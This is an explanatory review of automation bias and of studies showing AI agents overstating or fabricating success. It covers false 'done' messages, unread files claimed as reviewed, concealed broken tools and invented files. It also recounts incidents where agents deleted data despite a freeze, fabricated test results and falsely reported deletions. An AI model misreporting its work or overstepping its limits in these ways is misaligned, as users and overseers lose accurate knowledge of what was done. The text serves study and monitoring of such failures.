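Telling people that an aid can fail seems to do little. The Berlin students had been warned of this and told to check, but 43% of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It reports the bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent it.

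Letting people experience a failure works better. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start, 2 accepted another at the end. In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this difference lasted through all four half-hour blocks. Nobody retested the students after the experiment, and the difference in errors is based on only eleven students who accepted a wrong diagnosis.

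Experiencing a failure may also make operators more careful only about that kind of failure. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 participants trained on a similar simulation. Some experienced faults that the aid failed to announce, while others were only told that this could happen. The first group later watched more closely for unannounced faults and made fewer errors of omission. However, they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and they made as many errors of commission as the others. A trainer who wants operators to watch for both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses would probably have to demonstrate both.

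Varying the automation's reliability kept people alert in 1993, but a power company is unlikely to degrade its alarms every ten minutes on purpose. A more practical idea is to leave the operator some of the work. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only gave a diagnosis, one that also listed the necessary actions, and one that carried them out once the student agreed. In groups of 14, 6, 7 and 5 students respectively accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the experiment gives no sign that the extra work protected them, though groups this small could hide a moderate difference. Students with the most automated aid did skip more of the checks that required adjusting the system. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Wrong advice harmed the pilots' decisions more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where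 the ice was.

Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the operator's attitude, so managers respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. The Berlin results partly support this view. The term covers a student who skips a difficult test, one who looks at the information without taking it in, and one who sides with the aid despite knowing that the information contradicts it. An easier test might help the first student but would do nothing for the third.

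### From students to operators

Most participants in these experiments were students or others without professional experience of the task, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found both complacency and automation bias among experts too. The experiments' short duration is a bigger limitation. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress into a few hours what normally develops over months or years.

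In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the first wrong one. Three of the 22 students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses accepted it, compared with six of the 22 who had seen five. Both runs were short, so this hardly settles what happens after years of good service. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute some over-reliance to a long period of correct operation before the first failure. The Royal Majesty's officers, who had seen three years of reliable satellite positions, fit this description.

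People also differ in how easily they are misled. Most students in the second experiment rejected the wrong diagnosis, including most of those who had never seen the aid fail. MITRE describes a questionnaire that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed in the early 1990s to measure a person's potential for complacency. An average error rate can therefore hide a few people who are often misled among many who rarely are.

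Newer experiments have reproduced the central result. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports a simulated air traffic control task in which participants had to detect aircraft on conflicting courses. Participants with a decision aid were more accurate than unaided participants when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong, the same pattern the Berlin students had shown a decade earlier.

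People can also misuse an aid by rejecting correct advice. In a visual search task under time pressure, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* found that people working with an aid mostly performed worse than the aid alone. When the aid's advice contradicted their own assessment, it no longer protected them from the effects of time pressure. A designer who responded to the Berlin results by making operators generally more suspicious could therefore cause them to reject correct advice more often than they caught additional errors.

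## Controlled tests of what AI agents say they have done

An AI agent had to log in to a practice website. It entered a username and password, clicked the login button and reached a page with a "Logout" link. In its record of the next step, it correctly cited that link as evidence that the login had worked. It then clicked the link and logged itself out. Its final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login", although a "Login" link means that nobody is logged in.

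The tester, who worked alone, caught the mistake because a separate program read the page after the agent had stopped. The program looked for a sign of success that the tester had chosen beforehand and never shown to the agent. It used the agent's message only as a claim to compare with the confirmed state.

Running on the model Llama 3.3, the agent falsely reported success in 34 of 89 login runs. The share ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions. Another model, Mistral Small, stopped when it reached the page with the "Logout" link and reported correctly. When the tester added three links above "Logout", which had been the first link on the page, Llama made no false reports in 26 runs. The agent probably still took one step too many, but the extra click no longer did any harm. A small layout change can therefore make an agent look reliable even though its behavior has not changed.

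The tester also gave four tasks to Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, with 20 runs for each combination of task and model. Of these 160 runs, 91 ended in false success, and no agent reported that it had failed. But when the tester cut off Mistral's session halfway through a login, so that the login page came back, Mistral reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Nobody else has repeated these tests, and the 89 runs with the Llama model can't be repeated because the company that hosted it has withdrawn it.

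### Claims of success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared claims with records on a much larger scale, using 9,876 published runs of the tau2-bench test. In each run, an agent deals with a simulated customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase. The agent uses tools to look things up and make changes. A program then checks whether the system's final state matches the one the task required. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

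The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by checking the agents' closing messages against lists of phrases. A message with words such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as false success, and one with words such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Advani then checked 200 cases from the first two groups by hand and agreed with the automatic label in 91.5% of them.

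Each label combines the wording of one message with a pass or fail for the whole task, so the labels don't show that every claim in those 616 messages was false. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a new delivery address, and the agent makes the refund, reports it correctly and forgets the address. The rule could label this as false success although the sentence about the refund is true. The label is still useful, because the user would misunderstand what had happened.

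| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | False success as a share of failed runs | False success as a share of "done" messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 7% |

In retail, 47% of failures were false successes, but this doesn't mean that nearly half of an agent's claims of success are false. A customer has only a message saying that the task is done, so she needs to know what share of such messages are false. Among the 9,876 runs, there were 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones. If agents announced every true success, as the last column of the table also assumes, 616 of 8,762 "done" messages were false, or about 7%. If they had announced only half of their true successes, the share would be about 13%.

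On the same assumption as in the valve example, an agent always writes "done" after a success. It also does so after 36% of its failures, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.8. The message lowers the chance of failure from 17.5% to 7%, which is useful, but the ratio is far below the 49 for the invented valve sensor. The models differed greatly. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, a ratio of nearly 8. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, a ratio of about 1.3, so its "done" was about as informative as the valve motor's acknowledgement.

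Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers. Advani found that when it falsely reported success, it had used this reasoning to explain why the requested action should have worked, without checking the state of the system, and then moved on to informing the customer.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, so an agent that wrongly says a phone is working may hear that it isn't. This could explain why false success was so rare there. If so, the result would encourage designers who want to add an independent check. Advani warns against treating it as proof. Only one set of tasks gave the customer these abilities, it produced 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The phrase lists might also fit talk of refunds and bookings better than help with a faulty phone. A fairer test would run the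 same telecom tasks with a customer who can check the phone and again with one who can't.

Advani found a higher figure in a second test, AppWorld, where agents handle tasks in simulated shopping, music and payment apps. Of 1,879 failures in which the agent recorded an explicit verdict on its own work, the verdict was "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which all date from before 2025, so the figure describes older agents rather than current ones. It is useful mainly for its method, because the verdict is a database entry and the result therefore can't come from a poor choice of phrases.

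Two of the four agent designs in AppWorld also closely resembled the command-driven valve light. They recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result, so Advani left them out. Among finished runs, their reports had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that "success" was equally likely whether the task had been done or not, and a user could learn from it only that the agent had stopped.

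### Why language models judged these claims poorly

Companies that run many agents can't have a person read every trace, so they often ask a second language model to judge whether the first one succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs. He scored each judge by the chance that it would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, and no judge exceeded that when given checklists or step-by-step instructions.

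This is partly because the judges took confident language as evidence. Three of them gave clearly better ratings to runs that ended with a confident message than to runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. When the judges compared two failed runs, they usually found the honest one more suspicious. That isn't a mistake in itself, since the honest agent has said that it failed. But if a company sends the runs rated most suspicious to a human reviewer, the reviewer will mostly see failures that the customer already knows about.

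Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing it helped little. Without the agent's closing message, Sonnet's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tools' replies, no judge scored above 0.61. Sonnet scored only 0.63 even when given the task's official requirements. The judges seem to have had trouble going through a long record of tool calls, deducing what the database now contained and comparing that with what it should contain. All five judges (Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are older models, so current ones may do better.

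Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges. Advani trained them on counts of words and word pairs in the runs, and they scored about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. If a reviewer could look at 10% of runs, the runs picked by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for those picked by the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flags would be false alarms.

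The classifier doesn't check the database either. It has learned which words tend to accompany false success in a particular setting, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20–25% of cases. A company could use such a classifier to decide which runs to look at first. Where more is at stake, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

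### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Agents also make claims about their work that cannot be checked from the final state. If a user asks for a security review of forty files, the files are the same afterwards whether or not the agent has read them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such claims with the trace of the agent's actions.

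Twelve models received the same five review tasks, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payment service was ready for release. All the files were short enough for the model to take in together, and all the tools worked. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if the model had received at least one line that appeared nowhere else. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

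Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these runs (52.8%) they explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 (27.5%) they did not mention the gap, and in 152 (19.6%) they admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up about four in five of the incomplete reviews.

Models with similar rates of unread files could report them very differently. Each row below covers 100 runs.

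| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok 4.6 rarely claimed a complete review, so it would look honest in a test that counted only explicit falsehoods. But its failure to mention unread files could mislead a user as much as a false claim, since someone who asks for a review of all the files and gets a tidy report will probably assume that the agent read them all.

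Again, the user doesn't know which runs are incomplete. If all 366 runs that read something from every file also claimed a complete review, 409 of the 775 such claims were false, or about 53%. (The share of incomplete runs with an explicit claim is nearly the same only by coincidence.) In Advani's test, about 7% of "done" messages were false. The gap doesn't show that newer agents are less honest, because the two tests use different tasks and check different claims. Smyth and colleagues also made their tasks demanding on purpose, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They say their rates should not be generalised to all work by agents.

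The test was lenient about partial reading. A run that accessed every file could have claimed to have read everything in full without penalty, though 17.8% of such runs read less than half of the lines.

A program listed the unread files from each trace, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then decided whether the agent claimed in its report to have read them, admitted the gap or left it out. This is much easier than working out what the agent had done, so any doubts that Advani's results raise about using a model as judge apply less here. A report that hints at partial coverage could still be hard to classify.

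To test whether the false claims mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed 77%. An honest report is therefore no sign of a thorough review, but it helps because the reader knows that somebody still has to check the rest.

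Many agents can hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to use subagents or prohibited them from doing so. With subagents, more reviews touched every file, but 83% to 100% of those still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. A main agent that relies on its subagents' reports is in much the same position as the user. Smyth and colleagues quote the developer Anthropic acknowledging that its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

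### Broken tools and missing files

The reviews were feasible, so an agent could always avoid a false report by doing the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, instead tested agents on 200 tasks that they could not properly complete, and checked whether they told the user.

The tasks had five kinds of obstacle. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken, or the file opened but did not contain the information the user had asked about. In others, the right file was unreadable and a similar one was next to it. In the rest, the agent had to download and analyse a document, but it had no download tool or the document did not exist.

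Averaged over eleven models, agents did not report the problem in 62.5% of tasks with a broken reading tool and in 76.4% of those with an irrelevant file. When the document did not exist, they made up a file in its place in 45% of tasks, and might then analyse it as if it were real. These percentages are calculated only from obstructed tasks, so a user can't use them to work out the chance that a given report is false without knowing how often her tools fail.

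The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied. When a document did not exist, GPT-5 never made up a file and always reported the problem. But with a broken reading tool, it failed to report the problem in 62.5% of tasks, exactly the average. An agent that is honest about one kind of failure may therefore not be honest about another.

Guo and colleagues examined three models more closely and found that requiring an answer in a set format raised the share of unreported failures, in one case from 47.5% to 87.5%. An agent has little room to report a failure honestly when the format has a field for the answer but none for a problem such as "could not open the file". Explicitly instructing the models to be honest lowered the rate of concealment from 63.8% to 25% for one model and from 83.3% to 50% for another.

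Guo and colleagues also gave an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the agent's reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when its download tool was missing. Such a tool apparently makes agents' reports more honest, but not enough for users to stop checking them.

### A false report and an intent to deceive

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, mainly because the agent's own log often records the obstacle. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), describes ten runs in detail. The logs contain lines such as "No results found!" or "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer that no source in the run could support. The model had the correct information available when it wrote these reports, so ignorance of the failure is a poor explanation.

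That still doesn't amount to an intent to deceive, which would mean that the agent wrote the false report to make the user believe it. A model might write the usual kind of ending for a task because its training made such endings likely, without trying to mislead anyone. The Berlin students who opened the right readings and accepted the wrong diagnosis also had the correct information in front of them, and nobody would say that they lied. The researchers selected the ten runs as examples, so the runs also can't show how often the logs look like this.

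The login agent is an even weaker case for deception, because a competent liar would not have cited the "Login" link. The link was evidence against the agent's claim, and anyone who looked at the page could have seen the problem.

Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by asking only whether a report contradicts the trace. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, because a grader who sees a convincing report may not check the work itself. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, and so never learned to distinguish the two. They did not test either explanation. They report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it then trained on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues'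 own test, three later OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-5.6, were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

An agent's intent makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on its report, since the customer has no refund either way. Intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do under supervision. False reports that come from habit should be about as common whether or not anyone can check the work, while those that come from a strategy should become more common where checking is difficult. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent in half of the runs that a program will compare its report with the trace.

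### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested it. Cards now cover false reports of work, but often in a form that is hard to compare with the independent tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, states in its summary that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "falsely claim to have completed tasks". This claim is based on an automated audit of the model in simulated scenarios. The comparison is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show how many reports are false.

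Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports from Anthropic's card that the preceding model, Fable 5, gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In this kind of test, the model has to summarise a coding session from a transcript containing planted failures that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests. The percentages are shares of these sessions only.

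Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, and it claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs, or 74%. Both this figure and the 4.6% can be right. In the coding test, the text that the model summarises records the failure. In the file reviews, nothing in the trace marks a file as unread, so the model would have to compare the files it opened with the full list. People also have trouble noticing what is absent, such as the guidance pointer that vanished from the pilots' display. Training may also have improved the kind of summary that Anthropic measures more than other kinds of report. A buyer who saw only the 4.6% would badly underestimate how often this model makes false claims about a long review.

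Later tests at Anthropic go somewhat further. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that the company has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits". *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), shows that the card for Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, covers impossible tasks and honesty under separate headings. Impossible tasks are close to what Guo and colleagues tested, but they would not reveal an agent that skips tedious work it could have done.

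According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 listed "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours OpenAI looked for in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the successor model, gained a note six days after publication saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Outside researchers told Fortune (2026) that this card did not give the number of test items in an internal benchmark of hallucinations (false statements of fact). That benchmark tests knowledge rather than reports of work, but the complaint applies to both. Finding no false reports in 20 trials is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that makes a false report one time in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of making none.

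Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights a figure in the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from the automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it makes the model report more honestly, false reports will be more common in ordinary use than in the audit, and a developer can find that out only by checking reports from real work against the records.

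## Case reports and session records from AI agents in use

Some developers publish the logs of their work with coding agents, so researchers can check agents' reports on real jobs rather than tests. The logs contain what the developer typed, what the agent replied and usually what its tools returned. News stories and users' posts add other incidents, mostly serious failures.

### What developers object to

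Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find each episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half the candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

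The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected, or about 3,640 episodes. For example, it might announce a successful upload, and the developer's next message would show that the upload had failed. Only broken instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. The study leaves out reports that nobody disputed, so the 22.58% doesn't show how many of the agents' reports were false.

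Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this does not necessarily mean that agents became less honest. Total episodes per user message fell over the same period, so false reports could have become rarer while their share grew. Command-line sessions were also concentrated in the later months, and misreporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes in command-line tools, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in misreporting's share for either kind of tool when they analysed the two separately.

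Most episodes (90.50%) took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the software. In the 1,504 episodes where the log shows how the problem ended, the agent fixed it after an objection in 91.49% of cases and on its own in 2.99%. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. That may be right, but the figures are partly a result of the method, because a mistake that an agent corrected before anyone objected would not have counted as an episode.

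### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these annotated cases of misreporting and kept those in which the agent had admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported. For 339 claims, they could determine from the records what the problem had been.

| Problem | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user all the results, but the search page still asked for 100. |
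| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list after adding four to the original six. |
| Faulty explanation | 42 | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although no test had isolated that component. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent edited a list on a settings page and reported the change as visible on a different part of the site. |

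Some claims belong to two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In 110 claims, the agent left out a required part of the job. In 71, the software did not behave as promised under some condition, and in 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program, in a test that took 19 milliseconds. It assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

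Another agent ran a program that checks code for errors and filtered the output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. FirstEnergy's technicians had made a similar inference about their restarted alarm computers.

### Real evidence about the wrong state

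In two of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent had real evidence of success, but that evidence did not apply to what the user had asked for.

In the first case, an agent uploaded a fix for a service that was already in use, then reported that the live version was "deployed and healthy". There was a health result, but it was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not started.

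The health result accurately described the old version. As long as that version kept running, the service could look healthy whether or not the new one had started, so the result was almost no evidence about whether the fix was live. A developer who asked for proof and saw the result would probably have been reassured, unless she compared the version number with the fix's.

In the second case, an agent had to update a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project's main code. An outside contributor had opened it from a *fork*, a personal copy of the project. The agent merged the changes on its own machine, and the result passed 225 tests. The agent then uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request took its contents from the contributor's fork, and the agent had uploaded the work to the project's main repository, so the pull request did not change.

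The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and asked why. The agent tried uploading again under a different branch name, which changed nothing. It then found the right repository and uploaded the work there. Afterward it read the pull request itself, which now contained the new version and was ready to merge.

Only the pull request could show whether the job was done. The 225 tests would have passed wherever the agent sent the code afterwards, and the successful upload showed that a repository had received the code, but not whether it was the right one.

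Yang and colleagues classified the first case as misattributed evidence and the second as overstated success, because in the second the agent had not finished the delivery. Both reports were harder to doubt than a claim with no checks behind it, since the agent could truthfully have told a user that it had run checks. To find the problem, the user would have had to ask which version or repository the checks applied to.

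### How common unfaithful reports are, and what they cost

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could. One of them annotated the resulting 435 reports and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24% (95% confidence interval roughly 33% to 42%). Of these 162 reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

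Fewer than 37% of the reports may have contained a falsehood, because a claim can be unfaithful by going beyond the evidence without being false. A single unfaithful claim is also enough for a report to count. The percentages that Yang and colleagues published when they tested a detector imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful, about one in five. This is a different measure from the roughly 7% of "done" messages that were false in Advani's benchmark data, where each run had a single verdict. The true share of reports with an unfaithful claim could be higher than 37%, because that figure excludes claims that the records could not settle.

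Yang and colleagues also found that after a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages, with a median of three. The agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. The median was 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than about 32. These times exclude the user's reading, thinking and typing between replies, but include time the agent spent finishing work it had left out, some of which would have been necessary even if the report had been honest.

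Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. After the first challenge, the figure was still 31%. The false reports may not have caused all of this dissatisfaction, because broken software annoys people even when an agent describes it accurately.

### Comparing a report with its trace

Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, to find unfaithful claims. It gives the language model GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the trace up to that point, without the user's later complaints. The model picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. The four categories of unfaithful claim guide its search.

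For comparison, the same model received the same material with only a simple request to find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

If a developer read only the claims that FaithDetector had not flagged, about 3% of them would be unfaithful, instead of 21%. In one report, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector found that the code used a "Load more" button instead, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because nobody had listed the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it.

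The language models that Advani tested as judges did little better than guessing, while even the simple request caught 60% of the unfaithful claims. The task and scoring differed, so the results are hard to compare directly, but part of the improvement may come from a more capable model rather than from the categories.

When the trace contains only an acknowledgement, FaithDetector can identify that a claim lacks support but not whether it is true. Yang and colleagues annotated the claims using much the same records, and they concede that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They have not tested whether the detector's warnings change what developers accept. They also caution that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

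### Four incidents

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to Slashdot, he then looked for the folder on his desktop and could not find it. Gupta, writing as anuraag2601, described the loss in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. After several failed searches, the agent told him it had lost his data. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) reproduced the message, which attributed the loss to a command to create the folder that had "likely failed silently" and said the agent had then "misinterpreted" the commands to move the files "as successful".

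If that explanation is right, the agent assumed its command had taken effect and based every later step on that assumption. Listing the folder before moving the first file would have revealed the problem. But the agent wrote the explanation after the event, and the word "likely" suggests it was guessing.

The same month, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. The agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly produced made-up test results and fake data.

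The agent admitted the deletion but told Lemkin that he could not undo it. He seemed to believe this, according to The Stack, although Replit's guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback and got his data back. The agent's confession was therefore only partly correct. People tend to believe a confession because confessing is usually against the speaker's interest, but an agent's admission is just another reported state. Yang and colleagues were right to check the agents' admissions against the records.

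A third set of incidents comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make several agents fail. The agents had email accounts, access to a chat server and their own machines. One researcher emailed an agent called Ash a made-up password as a secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when she insisted, it reset its own email software and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and saw that the message was still there. The reset had affected only Ash's machine and had cut off Ash's access to its own mail.

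In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post and demanded that it delete what it knew about him. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files and said "the record is gone", but the names were still in the text of the conversation it was working from. In both cases, Ash had removed one copy of the information and reported that none remained. Shapira and colleagues warn that such a report creates a false record of the system's state, which people and other agents may rely on. Their study shows that this can happen but not how often, because the participants were looking for failures.

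The fourth incident comes from a single user's account of a Google coding tool, *Antigravity bug* (2026). The tool displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that it had finished the feature and that all tests had passed. The user searched the whole computer and found neither of the new files, so the tests that supposedly ran from them could not have passed.

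When the user confronted the agent, it replied that the changes had been waiting in a temporary area and that it had invented the test results. This does not explain why the files were still missing after he had accepted them, and the agent said it could not tell why its commands had appeared to succeed. The report also contradicts itself, stating that none of the seven changes reached the disk but later mentioning that the user had found part of one. It is good evidence that the new files were missing, but weak evidence about the cause.

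### Which failures get recorded

Incidents like these come to light because someone noticed them and thought them worth describing. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined how this selection affects what such reports show. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected. In these posts they counted 6,623 failure instances, each a passage describing one failure, and sorted them into 23 categories.

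Of the complaints about agents posted on user forums, 679 (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had reported a job as complete but left one of 15 files unchanged. A single post can contain several complaints. The 10.3% can't be turned into a rate per task, because nobody knows how many tasks forum users gave to agents without writing about them.

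Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had experienced. The failures' ranking on Reddit had almost no correlation with their ranking in the survey (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so some of the mismatch could be due to chance. Before seeing the descriptions, only 36 of the 73 users could recall a specific failure, and none of them mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it said they had experienced it.

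Incident databases miss even some cases that were made public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared two large databases. One held 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other held 16, but only six were in both. If the two had collected their cases independently, this overlap would suggest about 53 such incidents in total, of which 23 were in neither. The real number is probably higher, because both databases draw on media reports and are likely to pick up the same prominent stories. Wang and colleagues also note that the entries record the interaction between the person and the agent less consistently than most other details, which makes it hard to tell why someone believed a false report.

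Session logs are more complete, but users still dispute only some of the false claims in them. Suppose that agents make 100 false claims that a button works and 100 false claims that they have checked a file for security holes. Users press the buttons and dispute 60 of those claims, but they notice only three of the false security claims. The log then contains 63 disputes, 95% of them about buttons, although both kinds of false claim are equally common. A similar bias may have inflated the 69.3% for overstated success, since users often discover a missing feature by trying to use it. Yang and colleagues also counted only cases in which the agent admitted the problem, which excludes false claims that the agent kept defending.

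Their random sample of 435 reports avoids these two filters, but it covers only public projects whose developers chose to publish their logs. Companies with private code may use agents differently and check them more strictly. Developers who gave up on a session may also have left no log, so the sample may miss some of the worst sessions.

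## User studies of people checking an agent's work

In a user study, researchers know which results are wrong, so unlike with session logs, they can count the errors people miss. They can also ask participants how sure they were.

### Hidden defects behind passing tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six short programming jobs to each of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. For each job, participants asked a coding agent to write one function. They could then read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or edit the code by hand. Before submitting the code, they had to run tests whose contents they could not see, and the code had to pass. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

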